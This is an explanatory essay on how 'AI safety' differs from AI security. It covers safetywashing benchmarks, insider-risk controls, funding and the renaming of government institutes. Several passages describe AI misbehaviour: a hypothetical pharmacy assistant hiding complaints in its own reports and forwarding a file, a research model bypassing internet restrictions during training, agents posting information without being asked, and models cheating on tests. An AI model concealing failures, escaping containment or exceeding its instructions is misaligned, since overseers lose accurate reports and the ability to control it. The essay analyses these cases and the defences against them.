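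A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. The popular Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy in language models because it rewards correct answers as well as good calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score may be useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, but it is misleading for comparing calibration across models.

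The researchers conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are open to safetywashing. They want new benchmarks to be published with their correlation with general ability, and developers to claim safety progress only when safety improves by more than general ability would predict. They would define AI safety research by goals that can be empirically separated from general ability. They don't trust agreements about proper use. One bias benchmark included a set of questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure.

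They also criticize much of alignment theory as a guide to research, because plausible verbal arguments often failed to predict the correlations. One argument they call "dubious" is that AI systems that score other systems must withstand attacks. Hendrycks, who wrote those parts of the study, had used nearly the same argument in 2021 to group attacks and alignment under one heading. The study's results don't refute the argument, because they measure only whether jailbreak resistance rises with ability, not whether jailbreak research helps anyone control a more advanced system.

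Another limit of the study is that a high correlation doesn't make an improvement worthless. If a more capable assistant gives fewer wrong doses, children are safer. Ren and colleagues reply, in effect, that such problems will shrink as models grow, so safety researchers should work on the problems that will remain. That is good advice about priorities, but it is a poor definition of safety because it would exclude dangers that other people are already reducing.

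The sample is also small. With only twenty-six models, a correlation between about −39 and 39 percent could easily be chance, so the result for human-written jailbreaks doesn't establish that stronger models resist less. Some of the models came from the same companies and shared training methods, which makes the effective sample even smaller. For weapons knowledge, the scoring almost guarantees a negative correlation, because the benchmark counts correct answers as unsafe. It measures what a model knows, not what the public can get from it once filters are running.

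The correlations may have changed since 2024. The models tested included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than those of 2026. The study contains evidence of such change, as some older robustness tests may once have measured a separate property but had become hard to distinguish from tests of general ability. The researchers recommend that developers recheck the correlations as they adopt new training methods. The study left out several areas with no established benchmarks, including hidden backdoors and transparency. None of the benchmarks in the table compares what an assistant reports with what it did, which a test of the pharmacy's sixth failure would have to do.

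### Treating the model as a possible intruder

Some companies now use security methods that don't depend on knowing a model's aims. On 10 October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised businesses to treat advanced models as "insider risks", a term for employees and others who could do damage with the access they already have. Nadella (2026) explains in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that the models are not necessarily malicious, but anyone capable with access to important systems can make mistakes or be influenced by an attacker. Businesses already manage these risks by checking identities, limiting privileges and recording activity.

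Nadella wants the controls on a model to be outside it. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s that a program should not be able to reach whatever restricts it. Some of his seven principles are ordinary workplace practice, such as telling people promptly when something has gone wrong. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*.

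The most important principle for the pharmacy is that no model should control both its behaviour and the evidence about it. The pharmacy broke this rule by letting the assistant report on its own performance. Suppose the inbox software, which the assistant can't alter, records 40 complaints, and the assistant's weekly report mentions 31. A clerk could find the gap in a minute without knowing the assistant's motives. The software's record would also show that a care home's file had gone to an unfamiliar address.

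Nadella is explicit about "setting aside the hard problem of alignment". His method limits what a model with bad aims can do and makes its actions easier to discover, but it doesn't give the model better aims. He also wants businesses to be able to read a model's written reasoning, though he warns against relying on it because nobody knows how to make it consistently faithful. He adds that using one opaque model to watch another may result in "nested black boxes". Microsoft sells tools for controlling AI agents, so it would profit if businesses took this advice, but the advice is sensible and most of it predates those products.

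OpenAI had a more direct reason to contain its models. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training bypassed restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and gained limited access. Monitoring software detected this, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). During the pause, the company was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites. In one case, the agents found public information and posted it elsewhere online without being asked (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

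By late October OpenAI was cutting off internet access for the training of its most advanced models, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company considers this the most responsible choice given the current state of alignment research and monitoring. It runs models in sandboxes that limit the files, tools and networks they can reach. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without each research project needing its own switch. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to search for weaknesses in the containment. Even so, the company admits it cannot guarantee that a more capable model will never escape, according to 凤凰网.

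This is close to the confinement that Yampolskiy and Fox discussed in 2012, when the machine was hypothetical. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker later claimed that AI safety, unlike cybersecurity, must never fail. The containment partly failed in September, but people had time to notice and respond. At least for models of 2026, then, a safeguard can fail without catastrophe, and the ordinary security practice of detecting a breach and repairing its cause is useful. People might have less time to respond to a much more capable model.

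The September incident is also hard to fit into Ng's comparison with laptops. The model was still in training, so nobody had built an irresponsible application with it or sold it to a careless customer. Calling the training setup an application would stretch the word to cover everything anyone does with a model, leaving little distinction between the technology and its uses.

A filter for harmful language would not have helped in this case, because the problem was the model's network access. But isolating a model is much easier during training than afterwards. A research model can learn without a live connection. The pharmacy bought its assistant to answer customers and send email, so it can't keep the assistant offline, but it can limit where messages go and require a person to approve unusual ones.

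### Remedies that the six failures share

Sorting the pharmacy's failures by remedy produces different groups from the ones on Microsoft's and Cisco's product pages.

| Remedy | Failures it could prevent or reveal | Use with more advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and replies | Insult; toxic gas | Blocking help with weapons |
| Refusal training | Insult; toxic gas | The same, with uncertain effects on a model's aims |
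| Data-leak prevention | Pasted source code; forwarded file | Little, unless a model itself tries to send data out |
| Limits on access and actions | Forwarded file | Isolated training; restricted agents |
| Records that the assistant can't alter | Forwarded file; concealed failures | Discovering deception, if someone reads the records |
| A check by someone other than the assistant | Wrong dose; concealed failures | Independent audits |

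Filtering insults and filtering text about making toxic gas have the most in common. A company that builds a good filter for one has much of what it needs for the other, which is the best technical argument for using "AI safety" broadly. But this argument applies only to misuse, and only when the dangerous material is recognisable in the text.

Of the pharmacy's problems, the concealed failures are the closest to loss of control. They resemble the stolen file more than the wrong dose. For both the concealed failures and the stolen file, the pharmacy needs evidence that doesn't come from the assistant, because the assistant's own account may be wrong. The wrong dose also needs an independent check, but a pharmacist can compare the answer with a leaflet without having to consider whether the assistant is adapting to the inspection.

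So the product tools that carry over best to a model with unwanted aims are mostly ones that companies sell as security, such as access limits and activity records. Companies sell the profanity filter as safety, but it helps prevent catastrophe mainly when a person is trying to cause one. Neither kind of tool replaces research on why an assistant would learn to hide complaints. A pharmacy with perfect records could catch its assistant hiding them every week and would still have to decide whether to keep using the assistant.

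## Whether the shared name brings money and adoption

In 2017 Sharkey hoped that money for work on ordinary AI would spill over into work on superintelligence if both belonged to one category. Companies that sell filters hope that customers will adopt AI sooner if they trust it. Together these hopes make a practical case for the broad term, but the case depends on three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that the name "AI safety" attracts money, that some of this money reaches research on catastrophic risk, and that product safeguards speed up adoption.

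### Fifty billion dollars or three

Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecast in May that the world would spend $51.3 billion on "AI cybersecurity" in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Grants for research on catastrophic risk are far smaller, but most of the forecast spending is on ordinary security products with AI built in, such as a virus scanner that uses AI to sort its alerts. The pharmacy would add to the total by buying one, even if it had no assistant to protect. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026), which draws on Gartner's more detailed reports, gives $49 billion for products with AI built in and only $3 billion for protecting AI systems themselves.

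Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which also makes grants, lists 13 main funders, with figures that total about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026.

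| Spending | 2025 | 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity | $25.9 billion | $51.3 billion | Security products that use AI, and protection for AI systems |
| Protection for AI systems alone | No separate figure | $3 billion | Products that protect models and agents |
| Thirteen philanthropic funders | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion | Mostly grants on catastrophic risk, with some other causes |

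The philanthropic total is probably too high. Some grants pass through two of the funders, so Manifund counts them twice. Others have nothing to do with AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away $34.33 million in 2025, but only about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The 2026 figure also includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area by 1 November.

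However, the total leaves out government programmes and what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams, which may be a great deal. One government programme, AI Forge, offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Two American agencies run it, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

Sales and grants are not quite comparable either. Customers' $3 billion covers salespeople and profits as well as engineering, while a grant promised in 2026 may last for years. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for the research group Epoch AI, for instance, covers three years. Still, philanthropists plan to give more than half as much as customers will spend on protecting AI, so the gap is much smaller than the $51.3 billion suggests.

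There is little evidence that the name "AI safety" accounts for either sum. Gartner's forecast has no market called "AI safety". Coefficient Giving attributes its growth to rapid progress in AI, a belief that very powerful systems may arrive within a few years, and the prospect of new donors whose money the field should be ready to use. It doesn't mention public enthusiasm for safer chatbots.

### The word that buyers use

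Security companies have also bought startups that make filters and tests for AI. In five prominent cases, the buyers mainly used the word "security" to describe the purchase.

| Buyer and startup | Date | Price | Wording of the buyer's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Robust Intelligence | Completed September 2024 | Undisclosed | "Security" |
| Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI | Completed July 2025 | Estimated at $650–700 million | "AI security" |
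| Check Point and Lakera | Agreed September 2025 | Estimated at $300 million | "Security" |
| F5 and CalypsoAI | Agreed 2025 | $180 million | "Security" and "guardrails" |
| OpenAI and Promptfoo | Agreed March 2026 | Undisclosed | Mostly "security"; once "security and safety testing" |

F5, which sells equipment that manages and protects internet traffic, is the only one of the five buyers known to have published the price it paid. SecurityWeek reported that the estimate for Protect AI came from unnamed sources of the Israeli news site Globes. The estimate for Lakera appears in CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*. CTech's *Cisco to acquire Yaron Singer’s Robust Intelligence to enhance AI security* gives only an estimate of Robust Intelligence's value at its last fundraising, which was over $200 million. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup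 Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) confirms that the terms of the Promptfoo deal were private.

The three known or estimated prices total more than $1.1 billion. But this money goes to the startups' owners, and it funds research only if they choose to spend it that way.

The sellers used similar language. Yaron Singer, who co-founded Robust Intelligence, spoke of "end-to-end AI security" in Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). Lakera's chief executive spoke of "real-time runtime security" in Check Point's announcement (2025), and Palo Alto Networks (2025) presented Protect AI as a way to extend its "AI security leadership". CalypsoAI's chief executive mentioned "unsafe outputs" alongside data leaks and compliance failures. Only Promptfoo's chief executive named safety as something the company would provide, promising "stronger security, safety, and governance capabilities"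 in OpenAI's announcement (2026).

Some of what these startups sold was nevertheless safety in the content sense. SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence* describes a platform that tests models for both "safety and security issues". SiliconANGLE's *New Cisco AI Defense solution safeguards AI applications and data* (2025) quotes Jeetu Patel warning that business leaders "can't afford to sacrifice safety for speed" when Cisco launched AI Defense, four months after the purchase. The word "security" seems to have attracted the money here, with tests for toxic replies included in the purchase, whereas Sharkey had expected the word "safety" to have that effect.

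CTech gives a simpler explanation of the demand. It describes Robust Intelligence as slightly ahead of its time until ChatGPT and Google's Bard began making embarrassing mistakes in public. After that, Singer found it much easier to explain to customers, such as banks, how a false answer could hurt them. This explanation doesn't depend on the name "AI safety", since the mistakes would have been just as embarrassing if the remedy had been called "quality control".

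### What reaches research on catastrophe

Even if the broad name attracted money for one kind of work, the money would still have to reach the other kinds. That is unlikely within the budgets of the big philanthropic funders, because they choose projects by the harm they prevent, not by what applicants call them. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited people to found new AI safety organisations, the largest of which could receive $200 million or more. According to Manifund, it automatically filters out proposals that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI. A startup with a better profanity filter could therefore be rejected even if it truthfully called its work "AI safety".

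Several funders also avoid the phrase when naming their funds and programmes. The OpenAI Foundation funds "AI resilience", and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many early researchers, closed in August 2026 and gave way to the Transformative AI Fund. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, renamed its "AI Safety Science" programme the "Science of Trustworthy AI". Manifund expects it to give $20 million in 2026, up from $10 million in 2025. Its budget doesn't seem to have depended on the word "safety", but this is only one funder, and by November it had announced no winners from its 2026 calls, so the example can't show that names are unimportant.

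Companies that sell AI products do pay for some research on alignment and loss of control:

- **The Alignment Project.** Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of this fund of over £27 million, which Britain's AI Security Institute runs. Some of the other backers are philanthropic.
- **Nvidia.** In October 2026 the chipmaker promised computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.
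- **Mercor.** This company, which supplies human experts to AI developers, committed $5 million in September 2026 to subjects that include misalignment and escape from sandboxes.
- **The AI Safety Fund.** AI developers and philanthropists set up this fund of more than $10 million in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a project on whether AI agents could carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The fund named no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down.

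Nvidia's promise comes closest to what Sharkey had in mind, because work on AI agents could mean either stopping prompt injection or stopping an agent from escaping human control. The broad description lets the company support both without saying which worries it more. But all the computing power could also go to prompt injection, and the company hasn't published how researchers will divide it. Microsoft sells filters and also funds alignment research through the Alignment Project, but nothing links the grant to its income from filters. It builds advanced models too, and would have reason to want them aligned even if it had never sold a filter.

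These sums are also small compared with philanthropic funding. The nonprofit laboratory FAR.AI secured over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. For a laboratory like this, the familiar donors still matter more than companies with safety products to sell. The OpenAI Foundation could change that, since its wealth comes from a company with a mass-market product. But its programme also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people, and the value of its stake depends on OpenAI's whole business, of which safeguards are a small part.

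### Firms with a mission and a product

People who fear catastrophe can also start companies that sell security products. The pharmacy might pay such a company to limit what its assistant can send, and the company's engineers could use what they learned to contain a more advanced system. Halcyon Futures, which supports new organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, invests up to $5 million in a company, and sometimes much more. It reports that it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies. BlueDot Impact, which began by teaching courses on AI safety, has joined the startup investor Entrepreneurs First in a programme for founders.

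These companies' profits may not return to research. Coefficient Giving also invests in AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, to avoid having a financial interest in companies affected by the AI policies it supports. If one of those companies profited from selling protection against prompt injection, some of the gain would therefore go to preventing malaria. That may be an excellent use of the money, but it would not be the overflow into research that Sharkey predicted.

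Tools can spread more easily than money. Promptfoo makes free, open-source software that tests AI applications for prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools. OpenAI now owns the company and has promised to keep developing the software. A researcher studying whether an agent will exceed its instructions could adapt some of those tests. OpenAI also has to contain its own research models, and Promptfoo's work on how agents misbehave could help. That benefit is a reasonable guess, as the announcement mentions only business customers.

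There is little evidence so far that product safeguards have replaced research on catastrophe, either. The clearest sign of competition is in pay. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to ask for larger budgets, partly so that they can offer higher salaries "to compete for top talent". AI companies have made researchers more expensive, but their hiring of people to make models more capable would have done that even if no one sold filters. Coefficient Giving also hopes that people will move the other way, leaving the leading AI companies to start safety projects.

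A shortage of staff also weakens the case for attracting money through a broad name. Coefficient Giving reports that the main obstacle to doing more is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by one of its employees, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, six times Mercor's whole commitment. If the estimate is right, the field would gain more from one person who can tell good proposals from bad ones than from several such companies. A name that brought in a thousand proposals about swearing chatbots could even do harm by using up that person's time. The employee was recruiting, and so had a reason to stress how much the jobs matter, but Coefficient Giving's spending plans support the post.

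### Filters in the classroom

In 2023 the education department of South Australia tested EdChat, a chatbot for schools, with nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers at eight secondary schools. The department worried that a model trained on the open internet would show students something harmful, so it added Microsoft's content filter to the chatbot. Simon Chapman, the department's director of digital architecture, said that without the filter in place from the first day, "we wouldn't have been able to proceed at this pace."

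Whoever has to answer to parents for what the chatbot tells their children can approve a trial more readily if software checks every question and reply. Chapman added that the filter let teachers concentrate on the educational benefits instead of watching for bad content. Shell also checked each input and output before its staff saw the result, so that many teams could build their own applications on one platform.

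But Microsoft published both accounts on the day it put the finished filter on sale, and sellers tend to choose satisfied customers for a launch. The department was still evaluating the pilot, and no similar group of schools had tried to introduce a chatbot without the filter. Chapman's account is good evidence that one cautious public body considered a filter necessary. It is unknown how many weeks the filter saved or whether the students learned anything.

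Companies may have reasons besides security to delay adopting AI. *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that Cisco's business customers were eager to use generative AI but had stalled because of security concerns. Gartner (2026) instead stresses that organisations are reluctant to make disruptive changes, prefer small gains in efficiency, and find it hard to prove that their AI projects are worth the money. If the pharmacy's directors can't see what an assistant would add, making it more polite will not persuade them to adopt it.

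Surveys could help to weigh these explanations, but only if they cover why companies delay AI projects. In Cisco's 2024 survey on readiness for AI, 95 percent of respondents expected AI to have a significant effect on computer infrastructure and security, but that prediction doesn't show that anyone delayed a project. Researchers could learn more by asking companies that had postponed one for the main reason, with harmful replies, data leaks, cost and lack of any clear benefit as separate answers. They could then return a year later to see whether the companies that had bought a safeguard went ahead sooner.

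Safeguards can also put people off. Check Point advertises that Lakera's software catches more than 98 percent of attacks and wrongly blocks fewer than 0.5 percent of harmless messages. At a 0.5 percent error rate, a pharmacy that receives 100,000 harmless messages a month would block 500 of them. Some would come from customers asking about medicines, who might go elsewhere. Whether the filter speeds up adoption overall depends on how many organisations would refuse to use AI without it and how many users give up because of it.

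### Testing the name by itself

Chapman praised "the content safety service", which was more or less the product's name. He would presumably have been as grateful for the same filter under another name. Schools already have a duty to keep children safe, so they may respond better to the word "safety" than a company's security department would, but that is a guess until someone tests the same product under different names.

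A seller could do that cheaply. It would show half the visitors to its website a page offering "AI safety" and the other half an identical page offering "AI security", choosing at random, and count how many in each group ask for a trial. If the true shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of visitors needed for each page is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

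The two constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. To distinguish 4 percent from 5 percent, the seller would need about 6,700 visitors for each page, which a large company could manage. The seller would also have to follow the visitors until they bought something or lost interest, because a request for a trial is not a sale.

It would be harder to show that the name moves money towards research on catastrophe. Good evidence would be a company or ministry that set up an "AI safety" budget because chatbots were rude or leaked data, then spent part of it on research on loss of control that it had previously turned down under a different name. Minutes of the meetings would be more convincing than the final accounts, which would look the same if officials had simply become more worried about advanced AI.

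The website experiment should also ask everyone who requests a trial whether the product would detect an AI assistant giving a child the adult dose. If the page that said "safety" attracted more customers, and more of them wrongly answered yes, part of the name's commercial value would come from a misunderstanding.

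## What happened to the public institutes named for safety

Between February and December 2025, the British institute, the American institute and the international network that links such bodies all dropped "safety" from their names. Ministers usually give a reason when they rename a public body, whereas a company can reword its website without explanation. If the broad meaning of "safety" had made the word a political liability, there should be some sign of it in the official reasons and the new remits.

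### Remits before and after

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, wanted it to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would focus on serious risks "with security implications", not on bias or freedom of speech.

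The American institute began under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order was titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the reason for the change and lists the centre's tasks. NIST renamed the centre again in autumn 2026, and its current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has a new version of the list.

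In 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

| Renaming | Stated remit before | Stated remit after | Official reason |
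|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | Abilities that criminals could misuse; effects on society, including bias; the strength of safeguards; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse; risks from the models themselves; no focus on bias or freedom of speech | The new name "better reflects" the focus and matches what the public expects |
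| US institute, June 2025 | As a founding member of the network: advancing AI safety, explaining the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to reduce harm | Voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks; comparing American and rival systems; finding backdoors in rivals' systems; opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation | An end to "censorship and regulations" |
| US centre, autumn 2026 | The list of June 2025 | Almost the same list, with "SI" in place of "AI" | The president's preferred term for AI |
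| International network, December 2025 | Research on risks, joint testing, shared guidance, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development | Measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI; building public trust so that people adopt it | Long-term priorities and the pace of AI development |

Only the British government said its institute would not work on bias. The network's change is the vaguest. Its 2024 mission statement mentions risks repeatedly, but the announcement of the new name doesn't mention them, and uses the word "safety" only when giving the old name.

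"Security" in these documents mostly means protection from weapons, crime and cyberattacks, and seldom the protection of a company's data, which Cisco and Microsoft sell under the same word. Neither institute would have much interest in the pharmacy's pasted source code, though they might want to know how easily someone could get instructions for a toxic gas. The American list comes closest to the product-security sense when it mentions guidelines for securing AI systems. It also covers backdoors, which could expose a company's files, but because of concern about foreign influence.

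The new British remit also still covers some content safety, but under the heading of security. Kyle counts child sexual abuse material as a crime and therefore a security risk, whereas a company that sells filters would class it as a content safety problem.

### Kyle's claim that the work would not change

When he announced the new name, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), described the new remit as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This doesn't match the founding document, which included bias. It may match what the staff did, since a public body can promise to study many subjects and then spend most of its time on a few.

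Kyle named other parts of his department that would deal with bias, including a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Albergotti's comparison with the US workplace safety agency suggests that dividing the work helps only if the other bodies have the money and authority to do their share.

The claim holds up better for catastrophic risk. Kyle's letter cites a warning in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute has since acted on that warning. It runs the Alignment Project, the research fund that several AI companies support. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it published RepliBench, which tests for the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself onto other computers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers cyberattacks and loss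 of control, as well as the use of chatbots for emotional support, which has little to do with national security.

In 2026 the institute helped the renamed network finish its first guide to good practice for outside organisations that test models, as described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). One part deals with "capability elicitation", or getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives a model poor tools may conclude that it can't carry out a cyberattack, when a criminal with better tools would find that it can. Good elicitation is useful whether the tester is worried about crime or loss of control.

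So Kyle was roughly right about work on cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI, and misleading about bias. The institute's publications show which subjects it kept but not how it divided its staff among them, so work on society's wider problems could have shrunk a good deal without disappearing.

### The American centre since 2025

CAISI continued to test models after the word "safety" was removed from its name. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST also lists joint work with the British institute and an agreement to help with evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. The centre's research blog has covered models that cheat on tests, a problem close to the reward hacking described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

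The US centre has had more trouble with its leadership and budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The news site PYMNTS still used the phrase "AI safety" in its headline, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In June a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it (*Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Roll Call, 2026).

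The second renaming followed an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of "the Era of Super Intelligence". It makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. People who feared catastrophe had long used "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human. NIST's page replaces "AI" with "SI" but otherwise describes the centre's tasks in almost the same words as in June 2025. A new name can therefore leave the stated work unchanged, which is a reason not to infer too much from the first renaming either.

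By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

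The centre still publishes guidance, so the Associated Press's report that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad if "research" includes guidance. On 24 November, NIST asked in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comments on draft advice about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. The centre has also issued advice on preparing for incidents while developers train and test models. A company could use both documents, but a hospital or a foreign government could not learn from either whether a particular new model is dangerous.

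One of its partners, the company Scale AI, published a test called DualChem in October. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Government officials chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 models. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered, and models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The pharmacy's assistant had the same difficulty with its chemistry teacher. Officials now study this as a national-security problem, and Microsoft and Cisco sell a filter for it under the name "safety".

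Some of the most sensitive testing has gone to an intelligence agency. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order of June 2026, provides for classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence. NIST's director is among the officials consulted on the design, but the order does not mention the centre that the Commerce Department renamed a year earlier to lead unclassified tests of similar abilities.

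### Three complaints about "security"

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the British government had explicitly removed bias from its own institute's scope. He mentioned scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that the public might turn against AI if governments ignored such harms. He also doubted that the government had any plan to deal with those harms elsewhere. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

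The Center for AI Policy worried more about accidents than about bias. It feared that the institute would consider only harms with a clear perpetrator, which it compared to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. A system that runs a power grid could fail disastrously with no criminal involved. The organisation raised this concern on the day of the announcement, and Kyle's later letter partly addressed it by mentioning risks from the models themselves. The organisation also advised American officials not to waste time on names. It thought they could copy the British one as long as their own institute kept studying both misuse and technical faults.

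Heidy Khlaaf, who accused AI companies of "safety revisionism", raised a different objection in a statement for the AI Now Institute. She welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the dangers of using advanced AI in defence, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could approve military systems before they were ready. Attackers might exploit weaknesses in the models or extract sensitive information from their training data. Khlaaf wanted evaluators to be independent of industry, while Kyle's statement presents partnerships with AI companies as a strength of the institute's work. If she is right, the word "security" on a report could falsely reassure officials.

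The experts quoted in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* came from security companies. Chris Sestito, founder of HiddenLayer, worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they had with social media moderation, although it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Just over three months later, Lutnick complained about censorship. Sestito still doubted that the new names would matter much, because he thought governments' efforts so far had been "largely ineffective anyway". Dane Sherrets of HackerOne said that some British safety work, such as preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material, seemed to be continuing.

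Some groups responded more favourably to the American renaming. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, approved of CAISI's focus on vulnerabilities and on both domestic and foreign models, and asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised the emphasis on voluntary testing and also asked for adequate resources, according to CIO Dive. The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director, so it is not clear that it has received this support.

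### Why the word went

David Krueger believes that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry confused "AI safety" with "wokeness" and used the confusion to dismiss other worries, including unemployment, autonomous weapons and human extinction. Krueger thinks this was easier because racial and gender bias had been major targets of early safety work on language models. Krueger isn't sure how well the tactic worked but thinks it led to some of the rebranding as "AI security". Krueger was a founding research director of the British institute, so is well placed to comment on Britain but less so on Washington.

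The administration attacked work on bias. In a November 2025 *Fact Sheet*, the White House touted a July 2025 order "to prevent woke AI in the Federal government" (The White House, 2025). The Center for AI Policy, which is not hostile to safety, also thought that some people had stretched "AI safety" to include emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue". Kyle made a point of telling Parliament that bias and free speech were outside the institute's remit. An attendee at the White House advisory panel had feared roughly this in 2024, that political fights over content would damage the term.

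But American officials were still using the word just before they dropped it. On 29 May 2025, five days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that kept "safety". An early draft of the press release gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. Two days earlier, Lutnick had described a place where people could ask "Is this a safe model?", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Perhaps somebody objected to the word at the last moment, or just preferred "standards and innovation". The drafts written between those dates would be better evidence of the reason than anything officials have said since.

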